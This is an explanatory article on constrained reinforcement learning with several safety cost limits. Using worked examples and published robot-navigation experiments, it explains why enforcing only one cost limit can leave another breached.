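# Keeping several safety costs under their own limits in reinforcement learning

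## What does it mean to train an agent under several cost limits?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures some harm, such as collisions. A designer sets a limit on the cost beforehand, and the aim of training is to find the behaviour that earns the most reward within that limit. Many tasks involve several harms, each with its own cost and limit, and the agent has to stay within all the limits at once.

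OpenAI's blog post *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine at the start, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving can still be profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate. A designer who also cared about speeding would set an acceptable rate for that too, and training would have to find a second fine.

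### A robot with a target and two kinds of obstacle

In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to reach a target among hazards, which it can drive through, and pillars, which it cannot. The state is the description of its situation that the robot receives at each moment. Here it consists of 60 numbers, 32 of them from two simulated radars, one for each type of obstacle. The action is the robot's next move, given as a pair of numbers. A policy, written π, is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In this experiment the policy is a neural network, and training means changing the network's parameters.

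At every step the reward is the distance the robot has gained on the target since the step before. The return is the expected total of these rewards over a run:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_t\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many runs under the policy π, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

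If the target doesn't move, the undiscounted rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever route the robot took. A drive straight through the hazards therefore earns the same total as a clean detour that ends at the same distance from the target, and discounting favours whichever route arrives sooner. Harm has to be measured separately, and this task uses two costs to do so. Each hit on a hazard adds 1 to the first cost, and each hit on a pillar adds 1 to the second. The limits are 25 and 20, for episodes of 1,000 steps.

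### The constrained problem

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of such a task. It consists of the states, the actions, the reward, a distribution of starting states, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_m$ and a limit for each, $d_1,\dots,d_m$. (Some papers write "threshold" or "budget" for limit.) The cost return $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $i$ over an episode under the policy π. The task is then

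$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i\quad\text{for every } i=1,\dots,m.$$

A cost return is an average, so a policy that averages 25 hazard hits is within its limit even if some episodes contain 40. (Formal definitions usually discount costs in the same way as rewards, but Zhang and colleagues compare the limits with average cost per episode in their learning curves.) The definition also rules out any trade between costs, so a policy that exceeds its pillar limit by one hit is in violation even if it is ten hits under its hazard limit.

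A policy is feasible if all its cost returns are at or under their limits. Each constraint taken alone allows some set of policies, and the feasible set is the overlap of these sets:

$$\Pi_C=\Pi_1\cap\Pi_2\cap\dots\cap\Pi_m$$

A policy that averages 10 hazard hits and 35 pillar hits is in $\Pi_1$ but not in $\Pi_2$, so it is not feasible. Adding a constraint can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it, so the best reachable reward can only fall or stay the same. The overlap can be empty even when each constraint can be satisfied on its own.

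Subtracting weighted harms from the reward is difficult because no one can work out the right weight from the desired level of safety before training, according to Ray, Achiam and Amodei in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym. A weight that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large can stop the agent from learning anything. The range between them can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it by a fixed amount for leaving a safe zone. The robot incurred very high costs when the penalty's weight was 1 and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5. With two costs, the designer would have to guess two weights together.

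Some researchers doubt that constraints help much, because a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. Ray and colleagues reply that the techniques for learning a reward from human data can also learn a cost. They conjecture that a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" would carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product.

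The formulation is older than deep learning. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and minimised one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. The book includes a chapter on controlling a queue with one server and covers linear programming and Lagrangian methods more generally. Linear programming finds an exact optimum when there are finitely many states and the transition probabilities are known. Neither condition holds for a robot whose state is 60 continuous numbers and which learns about its surroundings only by driving around in them.

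### One multiplier for each cost

The Lagrangian approach turns the constrained problem into one without constraints by giving every cost a price. For a CMDP the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\big(J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i\big),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

$\lambda_i$ is the Lagrange multiplier of cost $i$, and the bracket after it is the amount by which the policy exceeds limit $i$. Suppose an opponent chooses the multipliers to minimize $L$. If the policy breaks a limit, the opponent can lower $L$ without bound by raising that limit's multiplier. If the policy keeps every limit, the opponent can do no better than to set all the multipliers to zero, which leaves $L$ equal to the reward return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the solution of the constrained problem.

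The costs need separate multipliers because a shared one would penalize only their sum. With limits of 25 and 20, a shared multiplier would enforce a combined limit of 45, so a policy with 5 hazard hits and 40 pillar hits would be allowed despite exceeding the pillar limit.

At the optimum, under standard conditions, the multipliers satisfy complementary slackness, $\lambda_i\,(J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i)=0$ for every cost $i$. A multiplier can therefore be positive only if the best policy's cost is exactly at its limit, and it is zero if the cost is below the limit.

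As an invented example, suppose the robot has only two routes. The short one brings a reward return of 10, with 40 hazard hits and 10 pillar hits. The detour brings 6, with 10 hits of each kind. Always taking the short route would break the hazard limit of 25, while always taking the detour would leave much of that limit unused. The best policy chooses between them at random with equal probability, for an average reward return of 8, with 25 hazard hits and 10 pillar hits. Raising the hazard limit from 25 to 28 would let the robot take the short route 60% of the time and increase its return to 8.4. That is 0.4 more reward for 3 more permitted hits, so the hazard multiplier is 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.13. Raising the pillar limit from 20 to 23 would gain nothing, since the robot averages only 10 pillar hits, so the pillar multiplier is zero. Only the hazard constraint is binding, meaning that it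 lowers the best achievable reward.

Nobody knows the multipliers of a real task in advance, and primal-dual methods adjust them while the policy trains.

### How training changes the policy

Most of the methods for large CMDPs build on policy gradients. The agent runs its current policy, records what happened, and uses the record to estimate which small change in the network's parameters θ would raise the return fastest. A common form of the estimate is

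$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes the recorded action more probable. The advantage $A$, which multiplies this gradient, sets the sign and size of the update. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that a step in the resulting direction should make better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

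The advantage of an action is the return the agent can expect after taking it, minus the return it can expect from the same state under its usual behaviour. If the robot can expect a return of 4 from where it stands, and 5 if it turns left first, then turning left has an advantage of 1. The true advantage is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it, usually with a second network that predicts the return from each state. An estimate that uses the actual reward for one step and the network's prediction for the rest has little noise but is biased wherever the network is wrong. Adding up all the rewards that actually followed removes that bias but adds a lot of noise. Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues analyse, takes a weighted average of these two estimates and the ones in between, which use actual rewards for more than one step before relying on the network.

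Each cost also has its own advantages, and a positive value means that the action brings more of that harm than usual. A swerve away from a hazard and towards a pillar could have a positive advantage for the reward, a negative one for the hazard cost and a positive one for the pillar cost. Training on the Lagrangian combines these advantages into $A_R-\lambda_1A_{C_1}-\lambda_2A_{C_2}$, so a cost with a zero multiplier does not affect the update.

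The estimates hold only near the policy that produced the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, known as PPO, dealt with this by removing the incentive for large changes. Let $r$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big],$$

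where the clip function holds $r$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, typically 0.8 and 1.2. For an action with an advantage of 1, the objective stops growing once $r$ reaches 1.2, so there is nothing to gain from making the action still more probable. For an action with an advantage of −1 whose probability has risen by half, the two terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum picks −1.5, which keeps the full pressure to undo the mistake. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82. The same objective without a clip or penalty averaged −0.39, a figure that owes its sign to a collapse on one task. The clipped objective remains a reference point, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) begins its background section with it.

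### Early deep methods and the single cost

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the 2017 method of Achiam and colleagues, applied CMDPs to neural networks with thousands of parameters. At each update, it estimates the gradients of the reward return and the cost returns, then computes new multipliers to find the step that gains the most reward while keeping the predicted costs within their limits and the policy close to the last one. Because the predictions are approximate, CPO then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. If no permissible step exists, it takes one chosen only to lower the cost. The theory bounds how far a cost return can exceed its limit after one exact update, but the bound is loose because it contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99.

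The theory covers any number of costs, but Achiam and colleagues used a single constraint in every experiment. They trained a point mass, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid on two tasks, running in a circle within a safe zone and gathering apples among bombs. Their code relied on having only one cost, because the small optimisation inside each update then has a closed-form solution, and they wrote the recovery step for one cost as well.

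Even there, CPO's results are mixed. In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept the cost close to its limit, while the cost under a primal-dual method swung above and below it. Ray and colleagues later found that CPO performed poorly on Safety Gym compared with Lagrangian methods. Zhang and colleagues, on their own version of the four-legged robot's circle task, measured an average cost of 57.7 for CPO against a limit of 50. They also wrote that settings with several constraints or several agents were "barely tested in the previous work". They had a reason to say so because they were introducing a competing method, but the CPO experiments support their claim.

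## Why can obeying one cost limit leave another breached?

In single-constraint training, the algorithm enforces the limit on one cost and leaves every other cost out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A robot trained this way among hazards and pillars, with only the hazard limit in force, can keep that limit and still hit more pillars than a robot trained with no limits. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many existing methods consider only one constraint during training.

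### A cost with no weight

Yao and colleagues classify methods by the weights they put on the cost gradients. In a Lagrangian update, a cost with a zero multiplier drops out. Training with only the hazard constraint is therefore equivalent to fixing the pillar multiplier, $\lambda_2$, at zero. The number of pillar hits still changes during training because every change in the policy changes where the robot drives, but nothing in the update opposes an increase.

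In an invented example, the agent picks one of four routes at the start of each run. Every run along a given route brings the same reward and the same number of hits.

| Route | Reward | Hazard hits | Pillar hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 50 |
| C | 7 | 50 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The limits are 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. A policy here is four probabilities, and its reward return and cost returns are the averages of the corresponding columns, weighted by those probabilities.

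Suppose the agent starts by picking each route a quarter of the time, and training subtracts 0.04 from the reward for each hazard hit. With this penalty, A and B are each worth 7.6, C is worth 5 and D is worth 3.8, for an average of 6. The advantages are +1.6 for A and B, −1 for C and −2.2 for D. A policy gradient step therefore shifts probability from C and D, which bring only 5 pillar hits, to A and B, which bring 40 and 50. The advantages would be the same even if route B involved 500 pillar hits.

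### The best policy under each limit

With no limits, the agent always takes A. It earns 10 and breaks both limits, with 60 hazard hits and 40 pillar hits.

Now put only the hazard limit in force. The agent has to shed hazard hits, and it loses the least reward by shifting runs from A to B. Each shifted run gives up 2 units of reward and avoids 50 hits, a price of 0.04 per hit. (Shifting to D would cost about 0.11 per hit and shifting to C 0.3.) If $x$ is the share of runs on A, the limit requires

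$$60x+10(1-x)=25,$$

so $x=0.3$. The agent takes A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time, for a reward return of 8.6. Its pillar cost is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 50 = 47, which is 7 more than with no constraint and more than twice the limit. Route B avoids hazards by going through pillars, and the agent pays nothing for the exchange.

If only the pillar limit is in force, the agent meets it with the least loss of reward by shifting some runs from A to C. Solving $40x+5(1-x)=20$ for A's share $x$ gives 3/7 of the runs to A and 4/7 to C. The reward return is 8.29 and the hazard cost is 54.3, again more than twice the limit. The hazard cost is slightly below its unconstrained value of 60 because C happens to have fewer hazards than A. It still breaches its limit because C and D have the same pillar cost but C earns 3 more reward, so the agent never chooses D, although each run along D would have 45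 fewer hazard hits.

With both limits in force, the best mixture contains B, C and D. Writing $b$, $c$ and $d$ for their shares, the two limits and the requirement that the shares add up to 1 give

$$\begin{aligned}10b+50c+5d&=25\\ 50b+5c+5d&=20\\ b+c+d&=1.\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting five times the last equation from the second leaves $45b=15$, so $b=1/3$. The first equation then gives $c=11/27$, or about 0.407, and the remainder is $d=7/27$, or about 0.259. The reward return is 6.56.

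| Limits in force | Best policy | Reward | Hazard cost | Pillar cost | Worst normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A always | 10 | 60 | 40 | 2.40 |
| Hazards only | 30% A, 70% B | 8.6 | 25 | 47 | 2.35 |
| Pillars only | 43% A, 57% C | 8.29 | 54.3 | 20 | 2.17 |
| Both | 33% B, 41% C, 26% D | 6.56 | 25 | 20 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the largest ratio of a cost to its limit, so a value above 1 means a breach. Enforcing only the hazard limit barely lowers this ratio, because the pillar cost becomes the worst violation instead. A designer who looked only at reward and hazard cost would still prefer this policy to the one that keeps both limits, because its reward is 2.04 higher at the same hazard cost.

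Lagrange multipliers confirm the joint optimum. With penalties of 0.067 per hazard hit and 0.081 per pillar hit, B, C and D are each worth 3.26 after penalties and A is worth 2.74, so no other mixture of routes would do better. Each limit on its own needs a different multiplier, 0.04 for hazards and 0.086 for pillars. A designer therefore can't train once under each limit and combine the two resulting multipliers. With 0.04 and 0.086 applied together, C is worth 4.57, more than any other route, and an agent that always takes C has 50 hazard hits. A hazard penalty of 0.04 is enough when the agent can switch to B, but the pillar penalty lowers B's value, so a larger hazard penalty is then needed to steer the agent away from C.

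How much a neglected cost matters in practice depends on whether causing harm increases reward. In Safety Gym it often does. Ray and colleagues found that, averaged over the 18 tasks with constraints, the reward return of PPO with a Lagrangian penalty was only 24% of that of plain PPO, which ignores costs. Some of that gap may reflect poor training rather than reward given up for safety, since the constrained agents struggled to learn safe walking at all with the four-legged robot. Reward can also discourage harm. Safety Gym's pillars are rigid, so a robot that drives into one may lose time, and the reward alone then gives it some reason to avoid them.

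### When one constraint is enough

Training on one cost is enough if the best policy under its limit also meets the other limits, because adding limits can never raise the best reachable reward. In the four-route example, the hazard limit alone would be enough if the pillar limit were 47 or more, and the pillar limit alone would be enough if the hazard limit were 54.3 or more.

A designer can check this condition only by measuring the neglected cost, and the result can change whenever a limit or the reward changes. For any hazard limit $h$ between 10 and 60, the best policy under that limit alone mixes A and B, and its pillar cost is $52-0.2h$. Tightening the hazard limit from 25 to 10 therefore raises the pillar cost from 47 to 50. Below a limit of 10, even route B has too many hazards, so the agent starts to use D and the pillar cost falls steeply, reaching 20 at a hazard limit of about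 6.7.

Lowering the hazard limit to 6.7 hits per run, even though 25 are acceptable, would also keep the agent within the pillar limit. But the agent would then take B a third of the time and D the rest, which would reduce its reward return from 6.56 to 5.33. The designer could find the 6.7 figure only by monitoring the pillar cost, and it would be simpler to constrain that cost directly.

The four routes were deliberately chosen so that avoiding hazards on B means hitting pillars. In a task where slower driving reduces both kinds of hit, enforcing one limit may well lower the other cost too. Researchers compare the costs' gradients to tell the two kinds of task apart. The example shows that a neglected cost can rise, but experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in neural networks that learn by trial and error.

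### Why adding the costs together also fails

Putting both harms into the loss as one sum, with a limit of 45, has the same weakness as a shared multiplier. The four routes have totals of 100, 60, 55 and 10. The best mixture under the combined limit is 70% B and 30% D:

$$0.7\times 60+0.3\times 10=45.$$

The agent gets a reward of 6.8, with a hazard cost of 8.5 and a pillar cost of 36.5. Its hazard cost is 16.5 below the limit, and it uses that slack to exceed the pillar limit by 16.5. Unlike in single-constraint training, every pillar hit now lowers the objective, but only by as much as a hazard hit does, and the agent gets more reward from pillar hits.

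Weighting the sum does not solve the problem either. The best weights are the costs' multipliers at the joint optimum, in a ratio of 9 to 11, which give a combined limit of 9 × 25 + 11 × 20 = 445. The highest reward return under this single constraint is 6.56, the same as under the separate limits, but several policies reach it. One takes B about 64% of the time and D about 36%, and its pillar cost is 33.75, above its limit. The training objective does not favor the mixture that keeps both limits.

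A low enough combined limit keeps each cost within its own limit. Because neither cost can be negative, a sum of at most 20 means at most 20 hazard hits and at most 20 pillar hits. The best policy would then take B 20% of the time and D 80%, for a reward return of 4.8, which is 27% below the joint optimum.

### One cost in the benchmarks

At every step, Safety Gym's software returns a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object the designer has chosen to penalise, along with an aggregate cost, and the user chooses the constraints and limits. In their own experiments, however, Ray and colleagues "fold all safety requirements into a single constraint", with a limit of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps. The aggregate cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction, regardless of its source or how many occur at once. In the harder pushing task, where a robot moves a box to a goal, the cost covers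 both hazards and pillars. In the button-pressing tasks, it covers hazards, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

Because each kind of hit also counts at most once per step, the count for any one kind can't exceed the combined count. A robot that keeps the combined limit of 25 therefore has at most 25 steps with pillar hits. Keeping the combined limit is enough if every kind of hit has its own limit of 25 or more. But if the pillar limit is 20, a robot with 24 pillar hits and no hazard hits breaches it while keeping the combined limit.

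Using a combined cost also affects how agents are ranked. Among agents that satisfy the constraint, Ray and colleagues rank one above another if it has a higher return and its average cost over the whole of training is no higher. In the four-route example with a combined limit of 45, the mixture of B and D and the policy that keeps both limits each end with a total cost of 45, but the mixture has the higher return, 6.8 against 6.56. If the two had equal costs during training, this rule would rank the mixture higher even though it breaches the pillar limit.

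Two of the easier tasks contain an object that the agent can hit without incurring a cost. The object is a vase in the level 1 navigation task and a pillar in the level 1 pushing task. The three reported measures are return, aggregate cost per episode and average cost over training, and none of them includes these collisions.

Safety Gym's successor follows the same practice. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem for any number of costs. It analyses 16 algorithms in 54 environments, but its results for single robots give one cost per task against one limit of 25. Some of these tasks, such as running below a speed limit, involve only one harm, so a single cost is enough. In others, a single cost does not show the source of the violation. One task with a robotic hand sets safe ranges for three joints of the forefinger, and the cost is 1 whenever at least one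 joint is outside its range. If all three are outside and the hand brings two back, the cost is still 1, so the signal does not reward partial progress. The sample code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* also receives one cost number at each step and adds it up over the episode.

The habit also appears outside robot navigation, in a set of simulated power-grid tasks called PowerZooJax. One task constrains both overheated lines and shortfalls in reserve power. The software can record named costs separately, but its standard wrappers pass a single number to the learning algorithm.

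Researchers who want to study several limits therefore often have to alter the tasks. The environments that Yao and colleagues took from Safety-Gymnasium and a similar suite, Bullet-Safety-Gym, originally had only a single cost. They added separate costs for crossing a boundary or colliding, for driving too fast and for driving too slowly. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a navigation task like the one Zhang and colleagues built, with separate limits for hazards and pillars. Such tasks can show when reducing one cost has raised another. An aggregate cost of 25 or less is evidence about the total amount of harm, but it doesn't show whether a stricter limit on one kind of harm was met.

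### Why the best policy may have to draw lots

The joint optimum in the four-route example is a random mixture of three routes. Route A breaks both limits, B breaks the pillar limit and C breaks the hazard limit, so only D meets both limits by itself. Always taking D earns 4, compared with 6.56 for the mixture, and causes only 5 hits of each kind, which leaves most of each limit unused.

This follows from the problem's linear program, whose unknowns are the four shares. Its conditions are that the shares add up to 1 and that each cost stays within its limit. A linear program that has an optimum has one at a corner of the feasible region, and a corner has at most as many non-zero unknowns as there are conditions, not counting non-negativity. With no limits, the only condition is that the shares add up to 1, so one route is enough. One limit may require two routes, and two limits may require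 three. The optima in the example follow this pattern.

Altman's theory extends the argument to tasks with many states through occupation measures. An occupation measure records how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted if the returns are discounted. The reward return and the cost returns are weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem is again a linear program. It has one condition for each limit and one balance condition for each state, which makes the visits to that state match the arrivals. With $n$ states and $m$ limits, some optimal solution has at most $n+m$ non-zero frequencies. If the agent visits every state, it needs at least one action in each, so at most $m$ non-zero frequencies remain for randomising.

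*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves this bound for discounted returns, showing that randomisation adds at most M actions when there are M constraints. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K constraints never needs to randomise in more than K states, if there are finitely many states and actions and every fixed policy leads to a single recurring set of states. The four-route agent has only one decision to make, so both of its extra actions occur at that decision.

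The agent can also do all its randomising at the start. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result for decision processes that eventually end. With W constraints, an optimal solution is to choose once at random among W + 1 deterministic policies and then follow the chosen one. The policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in exactly one state. The lottery over B, C and D has this form, with three policies for two constraints.

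A fixed schedule can sometimes replace the random choice. Taking B 9 times, C 11 times and D 7 times in every 27 runs would give exactly 25 hazard hits and 20 pillar hits on average, but the agent would have to remember its place in the cycle. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* shows that this type of round-robin policy is optimal for long-run averages with a single constraint.

Policy gradient methods can represent randomised policies without modification because they already work with action probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) sets out such a method for finding the randomised optimum of a CMDP, but warns that the problem is generally non-convex in the policy's parameters. Gradient search therefore lacks a linear program's guarantee of finding the best mixture.

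Randomising can be unwelcome in a real system. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. In the four-route example, the lottery stays within both limits on average, but 20 of every 27 runs follow B or C and exceed one of them. Always taking D avoids this but earns 2.56 fewer units of reward.

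With four routes, anyone can find the best deterministic policy by checking each one. In general the task is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The 2024 paper gives an algorithm that finds approximate solutions in polynomial time for a broad class of constraints, including limits on expected costs, which answers a question that had been open for nearly 25 years.

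## What happened when agents were trained on one limit and measured on two?

The most direct test of single-constraint training on a neural network is Zhang and colleagues' Navigation experiment, which they adapted from Safety Gym. The robot has limits of 25 hazard hits and 20 pillar hits per episode. Each run lasted 10 million steps, split into episodes of 1,000 steps, and the algorithm collected 30 episodes for each round of updates.

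### Four runs of the same task

The first of the four runs used plain PPO and ignored both costs. The other three used Zhang and colleagues' new method, which adds a penalty to PPO's loss for any cost that exceeds its limit. One run penalised only hazard hits, another only pillar hits, and the last penalised both.

Each agent that trained on one cost kept that cost under its limit but exceeded the other limit. The agent that trained on both costs ended within both limits but had the lowest return of the four runs.

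Both constraints seem to have been binding. Removing either the pillar penalty or the hazard penalty from the joint loss raised the return, so each limit reduced the agent's reward while the other was in force. This inference assumes that every run came close to the best policy for its own loss, which is hard to check in a task of this size.

The hazards-only agent exceeded the pillar limit, so any time it lost by driving into solid pillars did not deter it enough. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss whether training on hazards made pillar hits more frequent than under plain PPO, as it did in the four-route example. A neglected cost can also exceed its limit because training leaves it unchanged.

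### A limit that mattered only later

Early in training, the agent broke the hazard limit but hardly ever touched a pillar. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the layout, which had many small hazards around the starting point and pillars where a robot moving at random would almost never reach them. As the agent learned to move faster, it had more trouble staying under the pillar limit.

After the first few rounds of updates, the agent stayed under the pillar limit without being trained to, because it could not yet do much. As it learned to reach the target, it also came within range of the pillars. A designer who looked only at the early costs could easily have concluded that the pillar limit was unnecessary.

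The joint run handled this change because its loss included a pillar penalty from the start. That penalty is zero while the predicted cost is under the limit, so the joint run and the hazards-only run began with the same effective objective. Their objectives diverged only when pillar hits became frequent enough to push the predicted cost over the limit.

Speed is a plausible explanation for the rise in pillar hits, but the published curves show only the return and the two costs, so they can't confirm it. Detours around hazards could also have sent the robot into pillars. Comparing pillar hits per metre driven with and without the hazard penalty could separate the two explanations. If speed alone were responsible, the robot would drive farther in each episode and hit more pillars in total, but not more per metre.

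### How much the experiment can support

The single-constraint agents in this experiment use the authors' own method with one term removed. The runs differ only in the costs that enter the loss, which isolates the effect well. However, the experiment covers only one algorithm, and its authors had an interest in showing that the full version worked best.

The results appear as learning curves, without a table of final costs, so the size of each breach is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report using five random seeds for their single-constraint benchmarks but don't say how many they used for Navigation. The comparison also covers only one task and one pair of limits. The hazards-only agent might have stayed within a looser pillar limit.

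The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. Nothing in the hazards-only loss discourages pillar hits, so it would have been more surprising if the agent had stayed under a strict pillar limit by accident. Finding out how often that happens would take experiments on more than one task.

Few published studies make the same comparison by training agents without a limit on one of two separate harms and then measuring that harm. The closest other experiments keep both limits throughout, put two limits on a single cost, or loosen a limit without removing it.

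### Bombs and mines

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, tested two limits at once several years before the Navigation experiment. Their method, Interior-point Policy Optimization, adds a log barrier for each cost, a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches its limit from below. In their original task, a simulated robot gathers apples in a square field and has to avoid bombs. For the two-limit test, they added a second kind of harmful ball, called a mine, and gave bombs and mines separate limits.

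| Apples | Bombs | Bomb limit | Mines | Mine limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.10 |

Each limit is an average number of balls per play, so a limit of 0.04 allows the robot to collect one bomb in every 25 plays. In all three settings, the agent converged to a policy that met both limits and still earned a high reward. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment with ten random seeds and reported the average.

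The experiment didn't include an agent trained on bombs alone and then measured on mines, so it doesn't test what happens to a neglected cost. It is also a mild test of separate limits, because the limits are almost proportional to the number of balls of each type. A single limit on the total would have had nearly the same effect. Suppose an agent is equally likely to hit any of the eight harmful balls in the first setting and collects 0.1 of them per play. It would average 0.0375 bombs, which is within the limit, and 0.0625 mines, which is barely over. In the other two settings, such an agent could meet both limits exactly.

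Liu and colleagues also tested a very loose limit, raising the bomb limit from 0.1 to 1 in a setting with eight bombs and no mines. An untrained agent collected about 0.8 bombs per play, so it already met the new limit. The average rose to about 1 under CPO, while under Interior-point Policy Optimization it fell to about 0.25, with a return close to that of unconstrained PPO. The choice of algorithm therefore had a large effect on a cost whose limit was not binding. But even 0.25 was two and a half times the original limit, so a limit that is easy to meet can't replace a strict one.

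### Two limits on one cost

A more recent experiment does remove a constraint from training, although both constraints apply to the same cost. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (*MDPO*, 2026) trained simulated robot hands under a cumulative limit of 35 on the total cost of an episode and a state-wise limit of 1 on the cost at any single step. Their method first changes the policy to improve the reward, then corrects it towards both limits, with a separate weight for each correction. On two tasks, one about safe joint positions and one about safe finger positions, they also trained versions with only one of the corrections.

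The agent with only the cumulative correction kept its total cost under control, but it generally violated the limit at individual steps more often than the full method did, because a brief violation adds little to the total. For example, a single step with a cost of 5 uses a seventh of the cumulative limit but is five times the state-wise limit.

Without the cumulative correction, the agent had few violations at individual steps but learned more slowly and less steadily. Zhou and colleagues report no breach of the cumulative limit in this run, so only one of the two removals led to a reported breach of the neglected limit.

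The state-wise limit could not have guaranteed this outcome. A hundred steps with a cost of 0.5 each would satisfy it, yet their total cost would be 50. Zhou and colleagues prove that meeting the state-wise limit is enough by itself if that limit is at most $1-\gamma$ times the cumulative limit. At their discount factor of 0.998, this would require a state-wise limit of 0.07, but they used 1.

Zhou and colleagues report these results as curves too, and they compare the cumulative-only agent's violation rate with the full method's, which is weaker evidence than a measured breach of the limit. Another comparison suggests that putting a cost into the loss may not be enough. They gave both constraints to three rival methods, including the penalty method from the Navigation experiment. Some stayed within the cumulative limit but still had notable violations at individual steps.

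### Loosening one limit at a time

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) report the clearest numbers in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. They give their agent the cost limits as input and vary those limits from episode to episode during training, so they can later loosen one limit and measure every cost without retraining the agent.

In one task, a simulated car pushes a box to a goal among hazards and pillars. The figures below are averages over five training runs.

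| Hazard limit | Pillar limit | Return | Hazard cost | Pillar cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 25 | 2.64 | 1.40 | 5.23 |
| 25 | 0 | 3.72 | 7.86 | 1.03 |
| 25 | 25 | 5.55 | 10.69 | 7.19 |

The costs stay well below 25 because the method penalises any episode that goes over the limit, whereas an ordinary CMDP limits only the average cost. When the limit is zero, the agent's costs remain slightly above it.

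The second row is the nearest equivalent of training on hazards only. Its hazard cost is about the same as in the first row, but its pillar cost is more than four times as high. If a designer considered three pillar hits acceptable, the agent with two strict limits would pass and the agent with only a strict hazard limit would fail. The third row shows the same pattern for hazards.

The last row shows that a strict hazard limit also reduced the pillar cost. With both limits loose, the pillar cost was 7.19. The strict hazard limit lowered it by about 27%, to 5.23, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. But the pillar limit lowered it much further. A neglected cost can therefore remain too high even when controlling one harm helps to control the other.

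Loosening a limit changes training less than removing it does. Moghimi and Ávila Pires kept a multiplier and a separate prediction network for every cost throughout training, so the agent still had a reason to avoid exceeding the looser limit of 25. An agent that had never been trained to avoid pillars might have hit them much more often.

The effect of a loose limit also varied with the type of cost. In one navigation task, the car incurs separate costs for driving through hazards, touching fragile vases, and setting them moving. With the other two limits at zero, raising the hazard limit to 25 increased the hazard cost from 2.66 to 5.89, and raising the limit on moving vases increased that cost from 1.67 to 5.16. Raising the limit on touching vases barely changed the number of contacts, which went from 0.34 to 0.38.

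The limit on touching vases mattered more when the other two limits were already at 25. Raising the contact limit from 0 to 25 then increased the contact cost from 0.98 to 2.19 and the return from 13.30 to 16.36. A car with more freedom to drive through hazards and move vases had more to gain from touching vases. Similarly, the pillar limit in the Navigation experiment became important as the agent learned to move faster.

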